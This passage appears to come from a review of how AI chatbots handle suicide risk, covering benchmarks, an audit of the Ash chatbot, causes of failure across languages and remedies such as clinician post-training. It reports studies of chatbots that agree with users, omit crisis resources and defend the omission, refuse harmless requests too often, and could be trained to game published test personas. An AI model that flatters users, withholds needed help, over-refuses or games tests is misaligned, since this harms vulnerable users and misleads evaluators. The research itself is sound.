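K-Bench's approach is fair to a chatbot that asks one question at a time and does not rush a frightened person through a checklist. But a score of 95 does not mean that 95% of people would get all the help they needed, because someone whose conversation ended without a safety plan still lacks one. The scores are more useful for comparing models within a test. Llama 4 Maverick scored 95.0 but ranked 113th of the 125 configurations, so it is relatively weak on both tests.

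K-Bench also offers little evidence that its simulated suicidal patients are realistic. The team compared the simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found considerable overlap. But the studies that produced those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison used only simulated patients with no risk. It did not directly test whether the suicidal ones sound like suicidal people.

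### An audit of real conversations

Real users avoid this problem and also say things a designer would be unlikely to invent. One user of Ash, the purpose-built mental health chatbot, had given it a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. Ash's risk detector missed the coded messages, but the chatbot itself decoded them and gave crisis resources.

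Stamatis and colleagues found this case in their January 2026 audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. All came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For September, the team followed up every conversation the model flagged at least once. This produced too many false alarms for the clinicians to keep reading, so for December the team required at least three flags.

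This left 800 conversations. Ash's detector had flagged 456 of them, and clinicians reviewed the rest. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the detector had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had given a crisis line anyway. The other three all concerned self-harm.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. The rate is low partly because the 800 include hundreds of conversations in which clinicians found no risk or the detector had already responded. Among the 80 cases that the detector missed, the failure rate was 3.75%. The detector alone missed 15% of cases (80 of 536), even if all 456 of its alarms were correct. The chatbot caught most of the cases the detector missed, so the audit is good evidence for having two safeguards.

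None of these figures includes cases the language model failed to flag. To look for such cases, clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing what either system had decided. Six of the 600 contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

When a sample contains no failures, a standard rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at three divided by the sample size, which here is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. Only 1% of the conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash missed the risk in half of those. Equivalently, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The real rate is probably much higher, given the 77 successes out of 80, but six relevant conversations are too few to establish that.

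The audit also checked only whether a crisis resource appeared. If Ash had given a crisis resource and then agreed with a user that nothing would ever improve, the conversation would have passed. The measure can also be too harsh. After one of the three failures, the user wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away.

Finally, some harms can't be counted because they leave no record. A person might stop replying because the chatbot upset them, but the log would show only that the conversation ended, not why or what they did next.

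### Who runs the tests

Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, ran the audit itself. An outside team could not have done the same work without the company's records, so if the company hadn't run the audit, there probably wouldn't have been one. But the company also decided what counted as a failure.

The same paper shows how much the choice of measure matters. Stamatis and colleagues put the 30 questions about suicide from McBain's study to Ash and six general-purpose models. Ash gave no direct answers to the high-risk questions, which looks very safe, but it also directly answered only 25% of requests for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. A company that reported only how rarely its chatbot answered could present both results as caution. Stamatis and colleagues published the full figures and acknowledged that directness is not in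 itself a measure of safety.

Spring Health, an American mental health company, created VERA-MH. Everyone who wrote the validation study works for the company and holds equity in its parent or affiliate, Spring Care Inc. The clinicians who provided the standard of comparison were also Spring Health employees, and they may have agreed with each other more than a mixed group would because they share training and workplace policies. Spring Health presents VERA-MH as a shared tool for the industry rather than a proprietary standard, and others can check its published code.

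K-Bench received money from a publicly funded British research network and from the company Kivira Health, which paid for its software. Kivira's chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, led the project with his wife, Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton. One of the engineers now works for OpenAI, whose models lead several of the rankings. He finished his work on K-Bench before joining, and OpenAI had no part in the project.

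In another test, mPACT, trained psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the test's maker, Mpathic, is a for-profit company that leading AI labs pay to help improve their models' behaviour. Mpathic therefore has some reason to find problems, since it sells help in fixing them, but also some reason not to offend its customers. Other tests have no commercial sponsor, such as the study by researchers at UL Research Institutes and Sentio University in which a chatbot withdrew as clients disclosed more risk.

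These interests make it more important that outsiders can repeat a test, although they do not show that any results are wrong. Anyone can run VERA-MH, but a developer could train a model to do well with its 100 published personas. K-Bench prevents this by keeping its patients, transcripts, judge instructions and code private, so outsiders have to trust the team's account of them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and let an independent body hold the test conversations.

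### Scripts, long replies and missing users

Some tests, including those of Heston and of Liu and colleagues, use fixed scripts instead of simulated users. The comparison is fair because every chatbot receives the same messages, but those messages don't respond to anything the chatbot writes. If the chatbot asks "Are you safe tonight?", the next message may be about poor sleep, leaving the question unanswered. Scripted tests can show whether a chatbot notices warning signs as they accumulate, but not whether its questions would have led a user to reveal more of them.

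Simulated users can answer a chatbot's questions, but then each chatbot has a different conversation. One that asks good questions may learn of a suicide plan and have to respond to it, while one that sticks to small talk has an easier conversation. A test can therefore penalise the better chatbot unless it also gives credit for discovering the risk.

Long replies can distort scores in both directions. They tend to gain points on DistressBench, but chatbots lose points on VERA-MH for giving resources in an overwhelming way. In VERA-MH's conversations, Grok 3's replies averaged about seven times the length of the user's messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about two and a half times. In practice sessions for the validation study, clinicians agreed less about chatbots whose replies were long and covered many things. Scores for the wordiest models may therefore be the least reliable.

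The tests also leave out many of the people who use chatbots. VERA-MH and K-Bench work only in English, and VERA-MH's personas mainly reflect life in the United States. Belli and colleagues warn against simply translating the test by machine, because indirect references to suicide differ between languages. The validated version of VERA-MH had no personas under 18, so a good score is very weak evidence about how a chatbot would respond to a 15-year-old writing in Polish.

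Both tests use APIs instead of the apps, so they miss crisis banners and other safeguards, as well as any problems that an app's memory of earlier conversations might cause. Belli and colleagues treat every conversation as independent, so VERA-MH cannot test whether a chatbot remembers what someone disclosed in an earlier one.

Results also go out of date quickly. Bentley and colleagues' peer-reviewed study, published in June 2026, tested replies from OpenAI models no newer than GPT-5. By September, K-Bench was testing GPT-5.6. Automated tests can keep up if someone reruns them, and K-Bench updates its public rankings as new models appear. But the judges are often commercial models too, and a company can change or withdraw one without notice. An unchanged chatbot may then score differently from one year to the next because the judge has changed.

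### What happened to the users

None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards. VERA-MH and K-Bench have no real users to follow, and the Ash audit examined only the conversations. A higher score means that a chatbot follows clinicians' recommendations more closely. That is a sensible goal, but some recommended steps may do little for people talking to a chatbot. Nearly every test gives credit for offering a helpline, for example, though nobody in Ajmani's survey reported contacting one.

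Stanford SPIRALS, an interdisciplinary team, analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Researchers can find patterns in such logs that a test designer would not think to simulate, but they cannot tell from these logs alone how common the patterns are or whether they also occur in the chats of people who were not harmed.

A study of suicide deaths would need a very large number of participants, because even among people at high risk, few die in any given year. Researchers could more easily ask whether someone told a friend, called a crisis line or saw a professional within a week. Suppose a company gave an improved version of its chatbot to a random half of the users who had agreed to take part, and 12% of them contacted someone, compared with 10% of the other half. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 3,800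 people in each group. Going by OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT alone has far more users at risk than that, so the main obstacles would be getting consent, protecting privacy and finding a safe way to follow up with participants.

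## How far missing training data explains the failures

Researchers often blame chatbots' failures on training data. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that models trained on little or no clinical material may lack the grounding to respond well to someone in distress. Elbarbary and colleagues attribute misjudged risk to training text in which extreme cases are rare. Neither team tested its explanation. "Missing data" can also mean at least three different things.

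| Explanation | What went wrong in training | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The text contained too little about suicide and how to respond to it | The model scores badly on tests of knowledge, and does worst in languages with little text |
| Missing examples | There was enough text, but too few labelled messages or clinician-written replies | The model does well on knowledge tests but badly in conversation, and a few hundred good examples help a lot |
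| Wrong lesson | There were plenty of examples, but they rewarded the wrong thing, such as agreement | The model's mistakes lean in one direction, and more of the same data does not help |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same chatbot. Missing examples and wrong lessons are especially hard to tell apart, because in both cases the model may have learned a lot about suicide and still respond badly.

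### What the models already know

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots with the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how well people judge replies to suicidal patients. It has 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. For example, one patient doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. In one reply, the clinician says that the patient sounds isolated, and in the other, the clinician asks why the patient thinks nobody cares any more.

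The test-taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between these ratings and the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better. The best possible score is 12.9 rather than zero, probably because the experts' averages are fractions and test-takers must answer in whole numbers.

| Who took the test | Score |
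|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American counsellors with master's degrees, after suicide training | 41.0 |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers at a Belgian suicide crisis line | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| American counsellors with master's degrees, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

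Claude did better than every group of people in the earlier studies McBain and colleagues collected, and even Gemini was about level with the psychiatrists. The human scores come from different countries and decades, so small differences mean little. Still, missing knowledge was already a poor explanation for the July 2024 models' failures in English.

The chatbots' mistakes were also mostly in the same direction. ChatGPT ranked the replies much as the experts did (a correlation of 0.93), but rated them 0.87 points higher on average. Over 48 replies that adds up to about 42 points, nearly all of its 45.7-point total. A model that knew little about suicide would probably rate some replies too high and others too low, so consistent leniency looks more like the result of learning something wrong.

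The test has two weaknesses. Researchers published the current version in 1997, so the models' training text may have included its items or discussions of them. Rating someone else's reply is also easier than writing one, and McBain and colleagues warn that models good at rating replies may not be good at writing them.

Moore and colleagues greatly improved language models' replies by giving them written instructions that summarised clinical guidelines. A short list of principles adds little knowledge about suicide, so most of the improvement probably came from knowledge the models already had. Missing knowledge is still a good explanation for errors about narrow facts, such as a hotline number that has changed.

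### Larger and newer models

If the relevant text is merely rare, larger models should do better, because they retain more of what appears rarely in training. Moore and colleagues found no clear improvement with size. They tested GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all four responded appropriately less than 80% of the time. The older Llama 2 did much worse, so the models had improved between generations.

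Larger models weren't reliably less stigmatising either. In a separate experiment, the researchers described people with and without mental health conditions and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. The largest Llama 3.1 model gave stigmatising answers 75% of the time, less often than the smallest version but more often than the middle one.

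The 2026 results are similar in some ways. On DistressBench, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B came third with 80.6%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (73.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (71.4%), both almost certainly much larger models. Newer versions were not always better. Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than Muse Spark 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 only because it returned fewer blank replies. Rein and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 (72.6% against 74.9%) on the conversations that both answered.

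In Stamatis and colleagues' test using the RAND questions, the share of high-risk questions answered directly also rose and then fell between versions, from 33.6% for GPT-5 to 78.8% for GPT-5.1 and 56.2% for GPT-5.2. These versions were released within months of each other, and the models' knowledge of suicide is unlikely to have changed that much and then partly changed back in that time. Changes in post-training are a more likely cause.

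Other tests show progress. Larger and newer models were better at detecting suicidal statements in Kalinich and colleagues' long transcripts, Transluce found far fewer harmful replies from recent models, and recent models got all of K-Bench's best scores. Size may therefore help models notice risk more than it helps them respond well. The fall in harmful replies could come from better post-training alone, since the companies changed both the models and how they trained them.

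### Incomplete replies that models prefer

Rein and colleagues looked more directly at why replies on DistressBench were incomplete. They paired a model's reply that had failed a criterion, such as giving a suitable crisis line, with a clinician's reply that met it. They then asked the model to pick the better reply, without telling it who had written either one or which criterion was at issue. In a second condition, they gave the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

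The main results cover 21 models and 3,687 failed criteria. The percentages are shares of the weight that clinicians had given to those criteria.

| What the model did | All criteria | Crisis resources | De-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Could tell, but did not prefer that reply | 85.0% | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Preferred that reply, but did not name the missing step | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
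| Preferred that reply and named the missing step | 7.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The 4.1% figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because even a person who knows nothing about suicide could pick out which of two replies contains a helpline number if told to look for one. The probe shows that models can apply a stated criterion, but a test like the Inventory is better evidence that they understand good care.

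The 85% figure is probably too high, because the clinicians' replies differ from a chatbot's in style as well as content. When Rein and colleagues used another model's reply that met the same criterion instead of a clinician's, models preferred the alternative in 34.0% of cases, up from 10.4%. Length also had some effect, but models still chose their own reply over the clinician's 92.8% of the time when the two were within 20% of each other in length.

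Leaving out crisis resources may sometimes be reasonable. Of the models' explanations for not including them, 39.4% defended the omission. A clinician might sometimes agree, for example if the person had just said they were on the phone to a crisis line. Rein and colleagues leave open whose judgment is better.

A model can also recognise that a step is missing without being able to supply it. In 300 conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked, the researchers showed the model its explanation and asked it to reply again. The new replies met only 53.2% of the criteria that the original replies had failed. Models' inability to write a complete reply may therefore matter more than the 4.1% suggests.

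The probe is strong evidence against missing knowledge as the main reason for incomplete help in English, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations. A model may favour incomplete replies because post-training included few complete ones, or because raters preferred replies that were pleasant and easy to read. Either would produce the preference that Rein and colleagues measured.

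### The same suicide calls in Arabic and English

Missing knowledge is a better explanation for failures in languages other than English. ROOTS, a large public collection of training text, covers 46 languages, but English, Chinese, French and Spanish make up about 70% of it, according to figures in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*. If a shortage of text causes failures, they should be more common in the other languages.

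The closest test for suicide risk comes from Lebanon. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 383 calls to the country's only suicide prevention helpline. The labels came from callers' answers to the Columbia questions, which operators had recorded. The researchers used a language model to translate the transcripts into English, then tested whether five models could identify high-risk calls, in which the caller had a method, an intention or a plan. They fine-tuned each model on 237 calls, once in Arabic and once in English.

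The table shows how many of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set each model found.

| Model | In Arabic | In English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8 | 13 |
| AceGPT, 8 billion (designed for Arabic) | 6 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT, 70 billion (designed for Arabic) | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models found more of the high-risk calls in English translation than in Levantine Arabic, the callers' spoken dialect, even though translation usually loses information. The same four also did better in English on a measure that accounts for false alarms. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger volume of English training text may make up for what translation loses. If so, the models lack knowledge of Levantine Arabic rather than knowledge of suicide.

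With only 18 high-risk calls, though, this could be chance. All five models judged the same calls, so a few that happened to be clearer in translation could have shifted every row of the table in the same direction.

The study also supports the missing-examples explanation. Before fine-tuning, the larger AceGPT model found none of the high-risk calls in Arabic. When given a high-risk call and another call, it scored the high-risk one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning on 237 calls, it did so 91% of the time.

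But rarity was only part of the difficulty. The training set for high-risk calls had about 71 positive examples, while a separate set for milder thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, had about 156. Although some smaller models did not, the best model in each language still did better on the high-risk calls. Ma and colleagues think this is because people talk about a plan directly, whereas milder thoughts sound much like general distress. More training examples may therefore be of limited help in detecting hints.

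### Harmful requests in many languages

Studies of harmful requests in general cover many more languages but contain little about suicide. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages, grouped by each language's share of the web. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in six with very little text, including Swahili and Burmese.

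That looks like missing knowledge, but the models' internal numbers suggest otherwise. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests in the ten well-represented languages and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference defines a direction, *v*. If *h* is the list of internal numbers for a new request, then

harmfulness score = *h* · *v*

and a higher score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones. In the six languages with little text, harmful requests still mostly scored higher than harmless ones. But their scores were lower than in the other languages, and often fell short of the level at which the model refuses. When the researchers artificially added more of *v*, many of the refusals came back.

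So the models often detected the harm but did not act on it, much as chatbots recognise a crisis and then leave out the help. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports the less hopeful result that requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the safety behaviour a model learned in English. The two findings may be compatible, because Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages, not just English. Either way, safety training in one language does not fully carry over to others.

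Models also seem to agree with users more where training data is scarce. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested in 38 languages whether six models were more likely to produce a reply that endorsed the user's view or one that did not. The models favoured the agreeable reply more often in languages almost absent from post-training than in well-represented ones, by between 11 and 36 percentage points. Two models with targeted training in some less common languages showed almost no extra sycophancy in those languages, but a lot in languages that the targeted training did not cover.

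This suggests that a wrong lesson and missing examples can make each other worse. A developer may train a model in English to stop agreeing with everything, but someone writing in Khmer may still get more agreeable replies. Some of the increase may be confusion. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeable one about half the time, which would look like a rise if it chose that reply less than half the time in English.

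Models are not always more permissive in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little data. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests too often, while others let unsafe ones through.

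Models' judgments of urgency can also vary with language. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 emergencies, not specifically about suicide, into 29 languages. People rated their urgency consistently, but models sometimes rated the same emergency anywhere from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language. Someone with moderate suicidal thoughts might therefore get very different advice in Nepali and in English, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

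Most tests of how chatbots handle suicide risk use only English, so they would not detect such a difference. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues limit their conclusions to English-speaking adults. *EMPATH* (2026) describes a new benchmark for Mexican Spanish, whose speakers hint at distress differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested chatbots in seven languages with a question about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts, but it examined which sources they cited rather than how safe their replies were.

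The evidence on age is limited. Models averaged 70.7% on DistressBench's conversations with under-18s and 71.0% on those with adults, and only two of the 25 models had a significant gap. This is only partly reassuring, because the checklists for under-18s did not require the different resources a minor may need, so a reply could score well without mentioning a parent or a school counsellor.

### Clinical design and the underlying model

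Elbarbary and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They reviewed 11 studies and concluded that a chatbot's safety depends on "clinical intentionality in design" rather than the underlying technology. If they are right, developers should worry less about training data and more about building the chatbot around an established method of crisis care.

Elbarbary and colleagues base their case mainly on two successful chatbots. In a small randomised trial, Jaspr Health, a tablet app for people in emergency departments, increased the evidence-based care that patients received. Cui and colleagues built the other chatbot by giving GPT-4 instructions based on a standard model of crisis intervention, and it did well on six measures, including ease of use and user satisfaction. Elbarbary and colleagues contrast these with the 29 apps in the Polish test and nine in another study, which mostly handled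 crises badly.

This is weak evidence because researchers tested the chatbots differently. Nobody ran the strict Polish test on Jaspr Health or Cui's chatbot, and the 11 studies measured success in eight different ways. The review calls the link between clinical design and results a "dose–response relationship", but it compares chatbots that had a clinical framework with chatbots that did not, rather than comparing different amounts of clinical design.

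The underlying model also matters. The models on DistressBench all had the same basic instructions, but their scores varied widely. The weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress. A clinical framework built on a model that weak would have to compensate for a lot.

The review's theory about training data fits its evidence poorly. If the main problem were too few training examples of extreme risk, chatbots should do worst at the extremes of risk. In the RAND test, which the review calls its most robust evidence, they handled the extremes well and had trouble with intermediate levels of risk. The study of veterans fits the theory better, but it tested older models.

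Cui's chatbot is still informative because its developers changed only the instructions and added no clinical training data. If it does respond well in a crisis, GPT-4 already had much of the knowledge it needed. The evidence from Ash is less clear because Ash differs from general-purpose models in its purpose and caution as well as its training data, which included psychotherapy records and experts' annotations. It gave harmful answers to 8.4% of test prompts about eating disorders, compared with 54.0% for the general-purpose models, but the comparison can't show which of these differences lowered the rate. The company that makes Ash also ran the comparison itself.

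### Scripted apps, detectors and language models

A fully scripted app has no training data in the usual sense. Its nearest equivalent to missing training data is a lack of stored example phrasings, since an intent matcher with more examples will match more messages. But extra phrasings won't help if the designers wrote a poor crisis reply.

The missing-data explanation is strongest for separate risk detectors. Trained classifiers depend heavily on labelled messages, which are scarce and often unreliable. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that existing detectors have needed separate datasets and training for each language. Some newer safety detectors cover as many as 119 languages, but their training data relies substantially on machine translation from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Translated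 messages carry over the ways English speakers hint at suicide and may leave out local ones.

Even for detectors, more data does not always help. If a dataset labels every indirect disclosure as "no risk", a detector trained on it will learn to miss those disclosures, and adding more examples labeled the same way would reinforce the error.

Missing knowledge explains few of the failures of current language models in English, except those involving local or recently changed facts. Missing examples and wrong lessons learned in training are both plausible causes of the other failures, and how much each contributes probably depends on the type of failure. Missing examples may better explain incomplete help, while wrong lessons may better explain harmful agreement.

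An experiment could help show whether the failures come more from missing examples or from ratings that reward agreement. A developer could post-train two copies of one model. For the first, it would add replies written by clinicians. For the second, it would keep the same conversations but have clinicians rate the replies again, so that agreement alone no longer earned a high score. If the first copy improved much more, missing examples would be the better explanation. No company seems to have published such a test, but outside researchers could run a small version on an open model.

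## What has reduced the failures

Developers have tried remedies at every stage, from changing the posts used to train suicide-risk detectors to alerting a user's friend. Many of the results are encouraging, but companies often change a model's training, instructions and safeguards at about the same time, so it is rarely possible to tell how much each change helped.

### Artificial training posts

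When real posts about a topic are scarce, a developer can have a language model write some. In a 2024 experiment, Ghanadian and colleagues had ChatGPT write suicide-related posts on a wider range of topics, then mixed them with 10%, 20% and 30% of the real Maryland Reddit posts. With 30% of the real posts, the classifier trained on the mixture matched or beat one trained on all the real posts.

A team that can get only a few hundred labelled posts may therefore still be able to build a decent classifier. But the experiment did not test shares of real posts above 30%, so adding more might still help.

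The 2026 follow-up, which found that rare topics became more distinct inside the classifier, measured this as

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the classifier's average internal numbers for posts about a topic and for unrelated posts. A distance of 0 means that the two averages point in the same direction.

| Topic | Real posts only | With artificial posts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
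| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

For immigration, the angle grew from about 10 degrees to 37, but some of that increase may reflect style instead of topic. The test posts about each topic were artificial, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. Only one of the two classifiers was trained on artificial posts, and it may partly have learned to tell ChatGPT's prose from a person's. That would widen the angle for nearly every topic, and the distance did grow for 11 of the 13. Style is probably not the whole explanation, since the distance shrank for hopelessness and unemployment, but a test on real posts about immigration would be much more convincing.

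*SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether artificial text can replace real posts altogether in training a classifier to identify symptoms of depression, including suicidal ideation. GPT-4o divided each of 14 symptoms into about 18 more specific experiences and wrote first-person lines about them. It also wrote lines combining symptoms that often occur together, and removed any that did not fit their labels. This left 18,254 examples, at least nine times as many as in any of the three real datasets the researchers used for comparison.

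The table gives macro F1, which here weights all the symptoms equally.

| Training data | Reddit, direct statements | Reddit, long posts | Twitter, figurative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts only | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Artificial text only | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Artificial text, then real posts | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |

The classifier trained only on artificial text scored lower than the one trained on real posts on all three datasets, even though it had far more training text. Kang and colleagues call the results comparable, which is reasonable for the first column but overstates the other two. The artificial-text classifier's Twitter score is also too high, because a language model rewrote the tweets in plainer words before the classifier labelled them.

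Training on artificial text and then on real posts gave the best results, but the improvement is clear only for the direct Reddit statements. In the other two columns, it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Poor labels may have limited the scores for the long Reddit posts. When a mental health professional relabelled some of these posts for an earlier study, agreement with the original labels was barely above chance (kappa of 0.09).

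The best argument for artificial text is that it transferred better between platforms. A classifier trained on it scored 0.778 on the direct Reddit statements, compared with 0.412 for one trained on tweets. Chatbot messages resemble neither tweets nor Reddit posts, so a detector for them needs to cope with unfamiliar styles. The comparison somewhat favours the artificial text, though, because the researchers took their list of symptoms from that Reddit dataset.

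The main risk is copying the generator's clichés. When Kang and colleagues asked for direct statements, language models often avoided blunt terms and wrote softer lines such as "I wish to disappear", so the researchers required clinical language for some lines. They also left out figurative language because it might blur the categories and cause false alarms. Two psychiatrists then rated how well 300 of the artificial lines conveyed the intended symptoms. Their average scores were 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5, but real messages are rarely that clear.

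A detector trained mostly on such lines will recognise despair in GPT-4o's wording. It may do well with a rare topic stated plainly, such as debt, but still miss a hint, such as someone asking who would take a nine-year-old cat. Artificial posts therefore seem more useful for filling gaps in topics than for training a detector to recognise hints.

### Post-training with clinicians

For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then post-trained the model to follow the guides. In its figures, OpenAI counts an answer as undesired if it does not fully comply with them.

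This definition of "undesired" covers replies that encourage suicide and, presumably, kind replies that omit a crisis line. A fall in undesired answers could therefore mean less harm, more complete help or both.

OpenAI measured the effect on conversations about suicide and self-harm in three ways.

| Measure | Earlier model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired answers |
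| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Desired answers rose from 77% to 91% |

The first and third results agree fairly well, since undesired answers in the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. This is a large improvement, but about one in eleven answers in the difficult conversations still fell short. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

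None of the three figures isolates the effect of the clinicians' work. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and the 65% may include the effect of those changes. GPT-4o was an older model that differed from GPT-5 in many other ways. The estimate from real conversations also depends on how well OpenAI can find the relevant ones. If its detectors missed someone's hint, the estimate probably left out the reply, both before and after the update.

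The company also set the standard, ran the tests and recruited the clinicians, some of whom had written ideal replies for the project. Transluce found that recent models almost never encourage suicide. This evidence of progress is more independent, but it also cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

### What the system cards report

AI companies publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the same update, which went live on 3 October 2025. A language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies it does not label unsafe. The later card for GPT-5.1 gives scores for the faster "instant" models before and after the update.

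| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

Unsafe replies in the "instructions" test fell from 14.2% to 5.7%, but the "intent" score did not change. Undesired answers fell by 65%, so that measure and the intent score probably capture different things. A reply can avoid everything OpenAI forbids and still leave out a crisis line or a question about safety. If the update mainly made acceptable replies more complete, undesired answers would fall while the intent score stayed the same.

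The largest gains were in mental health and emotional reliance, the two areas OpenAI was adding to its standard safety tests. Focused training helped most where there had probably been least of it, which fits the theory that the model had lacked suitable examples. Both scores then slipped in GPT-5.1, so a later model can lose an earlier one's gains.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. This can also exaggerate how much safer new models are than old ones. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. A test made only from the old model's failures would score the old model at 0% and the new one at 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's tests are not as extreme as this example.

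That card, from September 2026, also describes a test of whether models notice hints. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger typically becomes clear only when the messages are read together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all the test sets, and that results on self-harm also improved for users under 18. The model was also reportedly less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add excessive warnings, which suggests that the gains did not come simply from treating more people as suicidal.

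Anthropic tests whether Claude can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. A newer Claude model picks up partway through real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users shared through a feedback button. The earlier replies come from older Claude models, some of which handled the situation badly. Changing direction partway through is harder than starting well. The test can reveal a weakness that single-message tests cannot detect, but it does not measure how often Claude fails in ordinary use.

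In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic also reports some regressions in how the models responded when users discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by changing the instructions that its claude.ai app gives the models.

Comparing companies is much harder than comparing versions of one model, because each company writes its own test. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public documents of six AI developers and found that few clearly explain how they detect suicide risk, respond to it and judge whether the response worked. For Google's Gemini, the researchers list a filter for dangerous content in general, including self-harm. A single score for that whole category would show little about how Gemini handles suicide risk. They found no public safety framework for DeepSeek.

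### Written instructions and a crisis procedure

As Anthropic's repair shows, the main advantage of written instructions is that a company can change them without retraining the model. But they work only where someone includes them. Another company that builds a product on the same model through the API does not automatically get claude.ai's instructions, so it may have to find and fix the same problem itself.

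Instructions can also give a chatbot a whole procedure to follow. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, describe how they did this with GPT-4. They based the chatbot, Mind Guardian, on a model of crisis care that moves from assessment to intervention and then to treatment of trauma. Its instructions divide the conversation into five steps:

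1. calm the person, perhaps with a breathing exercise;
2. establish trust and promise not to judge;
3. find out what caused the crisis;
4. work out possible solutions together;
5. ask the person to commit to the plan, hold off from self-harm and seek help if the thoughts return.

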